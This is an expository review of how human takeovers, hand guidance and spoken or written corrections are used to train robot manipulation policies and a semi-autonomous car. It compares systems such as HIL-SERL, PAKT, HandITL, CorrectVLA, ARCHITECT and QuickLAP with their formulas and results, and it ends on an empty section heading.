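Software can learn from a push by changing the weights of a few features, but a large learned policy has no short list of weights to adjust, so researchers instead collect examples of what the robot should have done. A person watches the robot attempt a task and, when it goes wrong, takes over and steers it back on course. A computer stores the camera images and the person's movements, then uses them to update the policy.

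The person can take over by holding the robot's arm and moving it (hand guidance) or by using a separate device (remote intervention). A common device is the SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the robot's gripper. Most of the evidence that takeovers improve policies comes from remote intervention.

### Why the robot's own mistakes are useful

Experts rarely make a mistake when demonstrating a task, so their demonstrations contain little about how to recover from one. When a robot running the policy drifts slightly off course, its cameras show situations that were not in the training data, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

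Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a policy trained on clean demonstrations has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step. If it can never recover, it completes the task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If corrections teach it to recover from nine slips in ten, the probability rises to $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. More clean demonstrations might make slips rarer, but they would still contain few examples of recovery.

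Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot policies, points out that a policy trained to copy its own failed attempts would keep making the same mistakes. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy the person's corrections instead. In reinforcement learning, it also practises by itself and learns from the results, so it can become faster or more reliable than the person who corrected it.

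### What remote takeovers have achieved

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers. An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong. The program keeps one store of data from demonstrations and another from practice. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own movements go only into the practice store. Each training step draws half its data from each store, which gives the corrections extra influence.

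As in Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

where $a'$ is an action that the policy $\pi$ would choose in the next situation, even if a person is in control. This resembles the change that Orseau and Armstrong made to Sarsa, so a takeover need not make the preceding action look bad. But Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success. These make the program overestimate values early in training, which can make learning unstable.

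The researchers trained policies with takeovers for ten tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for a timing belt task that took six hours. Policies that learned by imitation from a similar number of corrections had an average success rate of 54 per cent on the same tasks.

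Without takeovers, the system reached only 48 per cent on the memory card and 0 per cent on the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations. However, it could learn without takeovers to flip an object in a pan, a task in which people would find it hard to intervene. HIL-SERL is still a standard point of comparison. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also uses SpaceMouse corrections, compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks.

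Physical Intelligence has used takeovers on a larger scale, training a VLA called $\pi^*_{0.6}$ with a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80. The robot has made twenty steps' worth of progress in ten, so those actions have an advantage of +10. The program labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on all of them with the labels attached. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "positive" label as part of its input, which steers it towards the better actions.

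Recap labels every human correction positive, which makes sense only if people's corrections are reliably good. But in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control corrected a simulated robot, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. It therefore seems safer to treat corrections as suggestions that the policy can improve on than as right answers.

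To teach a robot to assemble cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, the time limit in their tests, the 720 with takeovers would take 120 hours of robot time. The number of boxes completed per hour doubled, and the robot folded and labelled about 90 per cent of them within the limit. But on T-shirts and shorts, practice without takeovers raised the success rate above 90 per cent and hourly output by half. Amin and colleagues say takeovers help fix large mistakes but disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality and do little to improve subtler things such as speed.

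*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), from another group, adapts Recap, including the takeovers, to humanoids in shops. Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that one general model now performs as well as policies tuned for single tasks.

Remote correction may not require a control device. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a person draws a line or marks a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a draft movement, which the robot's main policy refines. After two or three rounds of training on such corrections, the average number of interventions across three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

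In all of these remote systems, people corrected the robot without touching it, so the systems' success shows that human corrections can help but doesn't show that touch does.

### A button that pauses the policy

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) replaces HIL-SERL's SpaceMouse with hand guidance. While the robot practises, holding down a button pauses the policy and lets the operator move the arm, so the operator can stop the policy and teach it in one gesture. The button also marks the contact as deliberate, so the software does not have to distinguish it from an accidental bump.

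Releasing PAKT's button returns control to the policy, whereas releasing the enabling switch on a factory robot stops the arm. An operator who panics and lets go of PAKT's button could restart the policy, so the robot still needs a separate emergency stop.

To make the arm easy to move, PAKT uses admittance control, which converts force into motion. In a single direction, the rule is

$$M\ddot{x} = f - D\dot{x}$$

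where $f$ is the measured force, $\dot{x}$ is the commanded speed and $\ddot{x}$ is its rate of change. The software gives the arm a virtual mass $M$ of 1 kilogram and a damping $D$ of 100 newtons per metre per second. Under a steady push, the speed settles at $f/D$, so 5 newtons move the arm at 5 centimetres per second. No spring pulls it back to a planned path, so it stays where the operator leaves it.

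The operator must not move the arm in ways the policy cannot copy. In the memory card task, the policy can move the arm about 5 millimetres in each tenth of a second. If an operator moved it 30 millimetres in that time and the software cut the recorded command to 5 millimetres afterwards, the data would pair that command with a 30-millimetre movement. PAKT avoids this by applying the policy's speed and acceleration limits while the operator guides the arm.

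Each task has its own image classifier, which provides the reward. Before training, an operator steers the robot through short trials and holds down a button whenever the images show success. This produces about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative examples. The negatives include near misses, such as a half-inserted memory card, because a classifier that counted these as successes would teach the policy to stop there. The reward is 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

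When the operator presses the button, guide mode starts from the arm's measured position with a commanded speed of zero, to reduce any jerk. Johannsmeier and Narang state that this does not formally guarantee a maximum force. In one test, the arm moved towards a hard surface until the software detected more than 10 newtons. The force peaked at 22.5 newtons because the software checked it only ten times a second. That peak is well below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, but the test does not show how hard the arm might press at another speed or in another position.

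### Hand guidance compared with a SpaceMouse

PAKT also has a better motion controller than HIL-SERL, so comparing the two complete systems would not isolate the effect of touch. Johannsmeier and Narang therefore tested a hybrid that combines the SpaceMouse with PAKT's controller. The robot had to insert a peg, a memory card, and two parts of a data-centre computer tray: a fixture and a busbar, which carries electrical power. For each method, an operator gave 20 demonstrations and then intervened during training. The finished policy then ran 100 test trials.

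In each cell below, the first figure is for the SpaceMouse and the second for hand guidance, both with PAKT's controller.

| Task | Time for demonstrations (s) | Success rate (%) | Time per successful trial (s) | Amount of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 199 / 183 | 100 / 100 | 2.25 / 2.17 | 2,690 / 980 |
| Memory card | 219 / 182 | 99 / 98 | 4.07 / 4.00 | 5,205 / 3,325 |
| Fixture | 194 / 177 | 98 / 99 | 1.87 / 1.92 | 2,026 / 1,342 |
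| Busbar | 187 / 146 | 98 / 99 | 2.09 / 2.03 | 2,920 / 1,327 |

The last column adds up the intervention rate over all of training, so it reflects how much the operator intervened rather than how many times. Hand guidance reduced this total by 34 to 64 per cent. It also saved between 16 and 41 seconds on the demonstrations, but the finished policies were about equally fast and reliable.

The new controller improved results more than hand guidance did. The original HIL-SERL system succeeded 88 per cent of the time on the memory card task and 85 per cent on the busbar task, and the new controller raised both rates to at least 98 per cent without hand guidance. It also accounted for most of the fall in intervention, which on the memory card task dropped from 8,780 to 5,205 with the new controller and then to 3,325 with hand guidance.

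A single trained operator, who knew which method was in use, did all the demonstrations and interventions. The memory card results are averages over five training runs, but each of the other results comes from one run. Hand guidance needed less intervention in all four tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the operator may have been better at guiding by hand. Johannsmeier and Narang did not report total training time or measure the operator's workload, and they call for a study with several operators.

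In one cited study, 20 people programmed an industrial robot. Using a gamepad took longer than guiding the robot by hand, but it produced shorter paths and lower contact forces. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand guidance with a joystick and hand gestures, but it measures how well the robot replays a recorded motion, not what a policy learns from it.

### Taking over a robot hand without dropping the drill

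Remote intervention is harder when the robot has fingers. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot with two hands, each capable of 21 independent movements. The operator wears motion-tracking gloves and presses a foot pedal to intervene. With ordinary remote control, the robot's hand copies the operator's. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, pressing the pedal makes the robot open its hand and drop the drill. The researchers call this a gesture jump.

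Their method, HandITL, copies only what the operator's hand does after the takeover. If $p$ is the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist and $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, the basic target is

$$p_{\text{robot}}(t) = p_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \big[p_{\text{human}}(t) - p_{\text{human}}(t_0)\big]$$

after scaling for the size of the hand. At $t_0$ the bracket is zero, so the robot's fingers stay where they are. If the operator then moves a fingertip by 1 centimetre, the robot's fingertip moves by the corresponding amount. The software also adjusts the fingers to keep pinch grips precise and avoid collisions.

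HandITL adds the operator's wrist motion to the policy's commands for the arms. This correction fades when the wrists are still. The operator can take over fully, or use a "copilot" mode to make small corrections while the policy continues to control the robot. PAKT instead pauses the policy during a correction, which gives the operator time for precise adjustments.

In a task with a bread clip, HandITL reduced the jump in the hand's commands by 99.8 per cent compared with direct takeover. In a separate test of picking up and placing parts, it cut the average time from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds and the number of grasp retries in ten trials from eight to one. However, operators pulled a drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials with HandITL, compared with all ten with ordinary remote control.

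Li, Huang and colleagues then tested whether corrections were better training data than new demonstrations. They started with a policy trained on 20 hours of remote demonstrations and added one hour of either corrections or new demonstrations. Across three long tasks, the policies trained on corrections scored 19 per cent higher on average. Copilot corrections generally worked best, perhaps because they stayed closer to what the policy did by itself. Each policy had only ten trials per task, but the comparison is fairly direct because the amount of added data was the same.

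### What touch adds and what it costs

Someone guiding an arm by hand can feel a memory card catch on the edge of its slot, whereas a SpaceMouse operator has to see it. This may explain part of PAKT's advantage, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of touch from the convenience of moving the arm directly. PAKT's policy receives images, positions and speeds but no force readings, so what the operator feels can affect it only through the movements they make in response. The arm's sensors also cannot distinguish the operator's push from the resistance of the slot.

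The way HandITL maps the fingers probably explains more of the difference between it and ordinary remote control than the operators' inability to feel the drill trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues say that operators sometimes needed time to adapt because they could not feel the trigger. But operators could not feel it with ordinary remote control either, and that method succeeded every time.

Hand guidance may also require less operator training, because the operator does not have to learn how a knob's movements correspond to the robot's. PAKT's operator practised with both methods until they could complete the tasks reliably, so the results do not show how quickly a beginner would learn either one.

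To guide a robot arm by hand, a person has to stand within its reach while its policy is still learning by trial and error. The person can also block the robot's cameras. PAKT's operator kept both hands above the robot, outside the view of its wrist cameras, but Johannsmeier and Narang note that an external camera's view of the work could still be blocked. If the operator's hands appear in the images, the policy might learn to rely on a cue that will be missing when the robot works alone.

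Hand guidance also requires one person per robot, and that person cannot hold two robot arms and position all the robot's fingers at once. A remote operator can switch between robots as their policies improve and need less help. A laundry-folding company that works with Physical Intelligence already tracks the number of interventions by its remote specialists as a measure of progress. Hand guidance is more practical for a technician preparing a single arm for a precise task than for a company supporting robots in hundreds of homes.

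## Correcting a robot with one sentence

A person can also correct a robot by telling it what it did wrong, without touching it or using a control device. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind with two learned policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy turns the camera images into a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy carries it out. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a new instruction, such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaces the robot's. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on these corrections so that it learns to issue similar ones itself.

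The researchers tested a two-armed robot on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate. Live corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and its stage. After retraining, the robot's success rates without any help were 15 to 45 points higher than before. But the low-level policy never changed, so a correction helped only if the policy could already perform the movement on command. Even with a person correcting it, the robot failed many trials.

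Many VLAs have had no special training on corrections. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which of these models' failures a person could fix with one sentence and no retraining. They call their method CorrectVLA.

### Four kinds of failure

The researchers ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks. The instructions were new to both policies, but many of the scenes were not. One annotator then sorted every instruction with at least one failed attempt (73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for $\pi_{0.5}$) into one of four groups.

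| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Asked for "the middle bowl" in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong object | Asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Right target, wrong magnitude | It reaches for the right cup but does not go low enough | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | It completes the first step and gives up on the second | 5% | 7% |

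In the third group, which Kwon and colleagues call execution misalignment, the robot has the right target and plan. It only has to move a little further or push a little harder, so they expected a small adjustment to its movements to be enough.

The two policies had nearly the same mix of failures, but that mix may depend more on the test than on robots in general. New instructions in familiar scenes are likely to produce misunderstandings. When the researchers later moved the base of a real robot and kept the instructions familiar, every failure in picking and placing was a missed grasp. The mix also depends on the annotator's rules. If the robot takes the wrong bowl, the annotator records a misunderstanding when the instruction referred to "the middle bowl" and a wrong object when it named the bowl directly.

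### From a sentence to a short bias

A person watches a video of one failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, translates this into an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window (1.0 to 2.0 seconds after the start). Each of the three possible sizes, "slightly", "more" and "much", covers a range of numbers. "More" means between 0.5 and 0.8 of the largest step the robot's controller allows, and the model picks a value in that range.

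The software then adds a bias to the movement that the VLA commands. If $a_t$ is the VLA's command at time $t$, the arm carries out

$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + w\,\phi(t)$$

where $w$ is the signed size and $\phi(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the window. Suppose the model picks $w = -0.65$ and $\phi$ peaks at 1.5 seconds. If the VLA commands 0.2 of the largest step downwards at that moment, the arm moves down at 0.85 of it. At 2 seconds the bias is back to zero, and the VLA finishes the task by itself.

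A sentence can have up to five such clauses, though most have one or two. The person writes the sentence once per task, and the software reuses it on later attempts. This works only if the robot makes a similar mistake at a similar time on each attempt. In simulation, the method recovered 9 of 10 failures in which the robot got stuck while putting a bowl in a drawer. It did worst on closing a drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

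### What the corrections repaired

For the simulation, Kwon and colleagues used $\pi_{0.5}$ and repeated only the failed attempts. On tasks like those in its training data, the policy had failed in 139 of about 2,000 attempts, and the corrections recovered 65 of those. On LIBERO-90, they recovered 33 of 328 failures. This second figure is low because most of the failures came from misunderstandings, wrong objects and abandoned plans. The 13 instructions in the magnitude group accounted for only 64 failures, and the researchers had written corrections for only four of those instructions.

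The results on a real arm were stronger. The researchers moved the base of an xArm7, a seven-jointed arm, from its position in training. They ran three sets of ten trials in each of several conditions and wrote one correction for every set with failures. Writing each correction took 40 to 80 seconds. With familiar objects, successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, they rose from 2 to 24. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 because the robot never got beyond the first step.

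Moving the base probably shifted every grasp in a set by about the same amount, which suits a constant correction. An engineer who measured how far the base had moved and added a constant offset might have done as well, but the study did not include that comparison.

### Recoveries by chance

A VLA chooses its movements partly at random, so a failed attempt may succeed when repeated without any correction. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this with $\pi_{0.5}$ on four other simulated tasks. In their system, a small network took control for 40 steps when the robot seemed stuck. On a task with a hammer, 63.5 per cent of failed attempts succeeded with this help, but 43.2 per cent succeeded when rerun without it. They detected no benefit on the other three tasks. A script that moved the arm back to an earlier position and let the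 VLA try again did about as well as the network on the hammer task.

Kwon and colleagues did not test a plain retry. They did replay one correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave and closing it, including those that had succeeded. Write $p$ for the share of attempts that failed at first, $\rho$ for the share of those that the correction recovers, and $\beta$ for the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

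$$\Delta = p\rho - (1-p)\beta$$

The correction recovered 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures. The number of successes therefore fell from 41 to 38, giving $\Delta = 0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$.

These figures are close to what chance alone could produce. If every attempt had an 82 per cent chance of success wherever the mug started, a plain second run would recover about seven of the nine failures and lose about seven of the 41 successes. Many of the 65 recoveries in simulation may have been luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the results on the real arm, where the researchers applied the correction to every trial and sets of ten trials went from at most two successes to ten.

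### When a model writes the correction

Kwon and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini the videos of failures and asked it to write the corrections itself. It had up to ten attempts, and none of its corrections fixed a failure. They conclude that a person contributes a calibrated sense of how large the miss was and when it happened.

This result also complicates the explanation that repeated attempts often succeed by luck. If they do, some of the model's attempts should have succeeded too, unless its corrections did enough harm to outweigh this effect. Retrying without a correction would have shown which was the case.

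GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the researchers gave it only a simple prompt. They doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap, citing an early test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. It interpreted the tasks well but misjudged lift heights and approach angles. However, that test did not involve writing these corrections, and nobody has reported how well a stronger model would write them.

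The human side of the comparison was also unusually strong because the researchers wrote the corrections themselves. They had already set the numbers behind "slightly", "more" and "much", and they revised any correction that did not work. They ran no user study, so it is unclear how well a first-time user would do.

### A push for the same failures

A push also has a direction, a size and a time, so it seems just as suited to correcting failures of magnitude. Someone who pressed the arm down as it reached for a cup would supply all three, without relying on a fixed range of numbers for the word "more". But Kwon and colleagues did not test pushes, so their study does not show whether a push or a sentence would work better.

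A correction is easier to time precisely with a sentence than with a push. The microwave correction lasted only 0.2 seconds, and hardly anyone could push an arm at exactly the right moment, but a person who writes the correction afterwards can pause the video and read off the time. However, the writer may have to wait for another attempt to see whether "more" was enough, whereas someone pushing the arm sees the result at once.

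This method also makes very little use of language. From the sentence, the software keeps only an axis, a direction, a size and a time window, which a person could choose from menus instead. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not compare the method with a menu interface.

### Saying "the other bowl"

An added movement cannot express "the other bowl", which Kwon and colleagues describe as a case of hypothesis space misspecification. The words identify the bowl, but that information is lost when the sentence is turned into a bias.

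The alternative, giving the correction to the VLA as a new instruction, can fail because VLAs are sometimes sensitive to wording. In one test in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ put an apple in a pan when the instruction was "Grab the apple and set it on the pan." With the apple in the same starting place but the instruction "Take the apple and place it onto the pan", it met only a fifth of the conditions for success.

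In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a language model to find instructions that work well for a robot. For each task, the model proposes a sequence of instructions, a second model writes 16 variations, and the robot tries them. The first model then learns from the best ones. In environments used for this training, its instructions improved the VLA's performance by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65 per cent on a real arm.

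Rewording an instruction can also make a robot perform worse, especially in unfamiliar scenes. The researchers therefore trained a predictor of whether rewording will help, and the system keeps the original instruction unless the predicted benefit is above a threshold. They set the threshold using test cases in which rewording had done harm, to limit how often the system accepts a harmful rewording. This limit is guaranteed only if new situations resemble those test cases. Rewording also can't help if the VLA never learned the necessary movement.

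### Changing what the robot pays attention to

A sentence can have a more lasting effect if it changes the features by which a robot scores its motions. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to edit the list of features. It can add a missing feature, generalise one that is too narrow, or mask (remove) one that is irrelevant. Demonstrations then set the weights, which determine how much each feature counts.

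The researchers illustrate this with an arm that carries coffee. At first there is only a bowl on the table, and the user, who wrongly thinks it matters, says "Go near the bowl", so FLEX adds a feature for distance from the bowl. A laptop then appears, the user says "Don't spill on my laptop", and FLEX adds another feature. When the bowl and the laptop end up close together, moving towards the bowl also brings the coffee near the laptop, so the user says to ignore the bowl and FLEX masks the bowl feature.

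Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The arm avoids both, which satisfies the user, but it avoids the phone only because the laptop is there. The software has no feature for the phone. This error stays hidden until someone removes the laptop and the arm carries the coffee over the phone. The user says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX widens the laptop feature to cover all electronics. Correcting the arm with a push can leave the same kind of hidden error.

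In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

The individual edits were less reliable than these scores suggest. In 105 separate trials of each operation, adding went wrong 8.6 per cent of the time, generalising 5.7 per cent and masking 3.8 per cent. If the errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit.

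Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes than the method that only adds features. The difference between FLEX and the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intent. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach, and nobody corrected a real arm live. In a separate test, they combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preferences.

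FLEX also needs the objects to be identified. In the experiments, the scene description already labelled the laptop and the phone "electronic", whereas a household robot would have to work this out from its cameras. The language model also relies on common sense, so it may misinterpret an unusual wish. Because FLEX uses words only to choose features, the emphasis in "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" has no effect.

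### Turning corrections into reusable skills

In Chen and colleagues' system, ARCHITECT, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) writes the robot's program by combining ready-made tools for finding objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. When the program fails, a person explains in ordinary words what went wrong. The model also receives a record of what the program did, which helps it find the faulty step. It then rewrites the program and saves the lesson in a library for later tasks.

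One person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". ARCHITECT turned this into a general skill for placing objects on surfaces of uncertain height. The arm moves down by at most 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a contact force of 5 newtons, opens the gripper and backs away. Because the instruction said "until", the length of the descent depends on what the robot detects. CorrectVLA could only have added a set amount of downward movement.

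The researchers compared ARCHITECT with $\pi_{0.5}$ and with a version in which a vision-language model wrote the corrections. An expert corrected each ARCHITECT program in up to five attempts before the test. The table gives successes in ten trials with a real Franka Panda arm.

| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ | ARCHITECT, corrections by a model | ARCHITECT, corrections by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto a plate | 9 | 8 | 8 |
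| Block into a basket | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Baseball into a bucket | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Apple and bread into a bowl | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Closing a drawer | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Folding a cloth | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Banana from under a cloth | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total out of 80 | 29 | 30 | 65 |

The comparison with $\pi_{0.5}$ is uneven because the VLA received no corrections or extra training, yet it still did better on the two simplest tasks. The last two columns are a better test of what people contribute, and they support Kwon and colleagues' view that people notice physical details that models miss. For example, a person can see that the gripper let go too far above a surface, which may be hard to tell from the robot's images when its depth estimate is wrong. But the two columns differed only slightly for folding a cloth and not at all for the banana and the block.

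Six people then taught the robot to stand a cup on a table, and afterwards to stand a pasta box on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library, and 0.83 with the skills saved from the person's earlier session. When nobody could correct the second task, the robot failed for all six participants without the saved skills and succeeded for four of them with the skills. The other two had each given only one correction on the first task. Corrections can therefore carry over between similar tasks, but six people are too few to establish how far.

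More corrections are not always easy to get. ARCHITECT's grasp planner is partly random, so if a poor grasp happens to work, the person says nothing and the library gains no skill. One remedy is to pool corrections from several users and tasks. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that does this, groups similar corrections and turns them into general advice and reusable code. Several complaints about how the robot opens doors can become one program that takes the handle's position and the door's size as inputs. The grouping also removes contradictory feedback. This makes sense for advice on turning a handle, but if two people in a household disagree about how close a cup may come to a laptop, the system could discard a preference that one of them still holds.

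## Combining a push with a spoken explanation

A spoken sentence can supply the reason that a push leaves out. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. In its main example, a semi-autonomous car is approaching a construction zone when the driver nudges the steering wheel, and the car moves away from some traffic cones. The nudge may also take the car further from a puddle and away from the centre of its lane, so the software cannot tell from the nudge alone which of these changes the driver wanted. It can tell if the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!"

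Participants in these experiments steered a simulated car with a gaming wheel or moved a simulated robot arm with a SpaceMouse, so none of them touched a real robot. The mathematics, however, comes from the work on pushing real robot arms.

### Two questions for a language model

In the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, which uses only physical corrections, the software adds a multiple of the change in each feature, $\Delta\Phi$, to that feature's weight. The features here include speed, position in the lane, and distance from cones, puddles and other cars.

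QuickLAP first sends the driver's words and the feature changes to a language model, GPT-4o. One call marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to what the driver said. A second call proposes the direction and size of a shift $\mu$ for each weight and gives a confidence $m$ between 0 and 1.

The software then combines everything in one Bayesian update, which starts from a belief and revises it according to how reliable each piece of evidence is. The starting belief is that the old weights are about right. The software holds this belief loosely for relevant features and very tightly for irrelevant ones. It treats the nudge as evidence about the weights, and the language model's shift as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants. The most probable new weight for each feature is

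$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\,\sigma^2 + 1}$$

where $\Lambda$ sets how tightly the software holds the old weight and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the language model's reading. With the settings in the paper, $\Lambda$ is 1 for a relevant feature and a million for an irrelevant one, and

$$\sigma^2 \approx 1.44\left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^2$$

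For a relevant feature, the weight therefore changes by an average of $\Delta\Phi$ and $\mu$, in which the nudge's share is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. That share is 59 per cent at a confidence of 0.5 and less than 2 per cent at 0.9.

The software also caps each shift at five times the change that the nudge made to that feature, so words cannot alter the weight of a feature that the nudge left unchanged. If a driver steers round the cones without braking and says "and slow down", the request to slow down may have no effect. The cap also reduces the influence of words from someone who can push only weakly.

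### One nudge with three explanations

Suppose the weights on distance from cones and distance from puddles are both 1. A nudge raises the cone feature by 0.3 and the puddle feature by 0.2, but the driver cares only about the cones. This example uses the rule and settings of Abi Nader and colleagues, with a step size of 1, but the language model's answers below are invented.

| | Nudge alone | Nudge and "Stay away!" | Nudge and "Stay away from the cones!" |
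|---|---|---|---|
| Features marked relevant | None needed | Both | Cones |
| Proposed shift | None | 0.5 for each | 1.2 for cones |
| Confidence | None | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New weight on cones | 1.30 | 1.38 | 2.18 |
| New weight on puddles | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

For example, "Stay away!" changes the weight on cones by $(1.44 \times 0.3 + 0.5)/(1.44 + 1) \approx 0.38$.

After the nudge alone, the car gives puddles almost as much weight as cones. Adding "Stay away!" raises both weights without widening the gap between them. After the specific sentence, cones count more than twice as much as puddles, so the car is more likely to drive through a puddle to avoid a cone.

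Even a vague explanation can help, because the language model is given the features that the nudge changed and may pick the one the person meant. In simulated driving tests, the average error was 0.51 with the nudge alone, 0.28 when the person added "Be careful", and 0.17 when they added "Steer clear of the cone".

### How much the words helped in simulation

In those tests, a simulated driver with known preferences corrected the car four times per run. The researchers measured error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to the same overall size so that only the relative importance of each feature mattered. They compared QuickLAP with learning from the nudge alone and with a "masked" version, which uses the words only to choose which weights to change and takes the size of the change from the nudge.

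| Road | Nudge alone | Masked nudge | QuickLAP | Reduction against nudge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's abstract claims a reduction of over 70 per cent against both alternatives. The reduction is that large against the nudge alone only on the two simplest roads, and against the masked version only on the road with a cone and a puddle. Averaged over all four roads, it is about 59 per cent against the nudge alone and 44 per cent against the masked version. The busier roads were probably harder because the simulated driver cared more about other cars than about cones, while every sentence was meant to be about the cones.

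QuickLAP may also have done better partly because it takes larger steps. A confident shift can move the weight by up to five times the change in the feature, whereas the masked version moves it only by the change itself. Testing the masked version with a larger step size would show how much of the benefit comes from the language model's estimate of the amount. That comparison matters because *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from the same laboratory, uses demonstrations to determine the amounts.

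In the manipulation tests, a simulated Franka arm carried a red block past a green block and a zone it should avoid. The spoken phrases included "Go left" and "AHH!". QuickLAP reduced the error by about 56 per cent compared with physical correction alone.

### Whether speech alone was enough

In Abi Nader and colleagues' simulations, the nudge helped mainly by showing the language model what the spoken words referred to. Their "language only" version removed the nudge from the update formula but still gave the model the list of feature changes the nudge had caused. This version did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 against 0.206 on the four-lane road. When the researchers also withheld the feature changes, the error rose sharply because the model could not determine what a phrase like "Careful!" referred to.

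The results with people were different. One study had 12 expert users, and another had 15 non-experts aged 22 to 35, many with technical backgrounds. Each non-expert taught the car by nudges, by the language-only version and by both together, on three different roads. They first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, then afterwards saw what the car had learned.

The combination produced lower error than nudges alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only version (p = 0.015), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. People also preferred it to both (p = 0.022 and 0.048) and found it more understandable than nudges alone (p = 0.023). They did not rate it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

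The paper also reports that the methods differed in how well the car seemed to collaborate (p = 0.048). However, the published test statistic, F(2, 28) = 2.714, corresponds to a p of about 0.08, so this result should not count as significant without a correction or further data.

Real speech was less tidy than the simulated sentences. Participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features. The language model's confidence should be low in such cases, so the full method relies more on the nudge. The language-only version cannot do this.

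Even in the language-only condition, participants had to turn the wheel to start a five-second recording. The study therefore supports combining speech and touch but cannot show which works better.

### When the words and the push conflict

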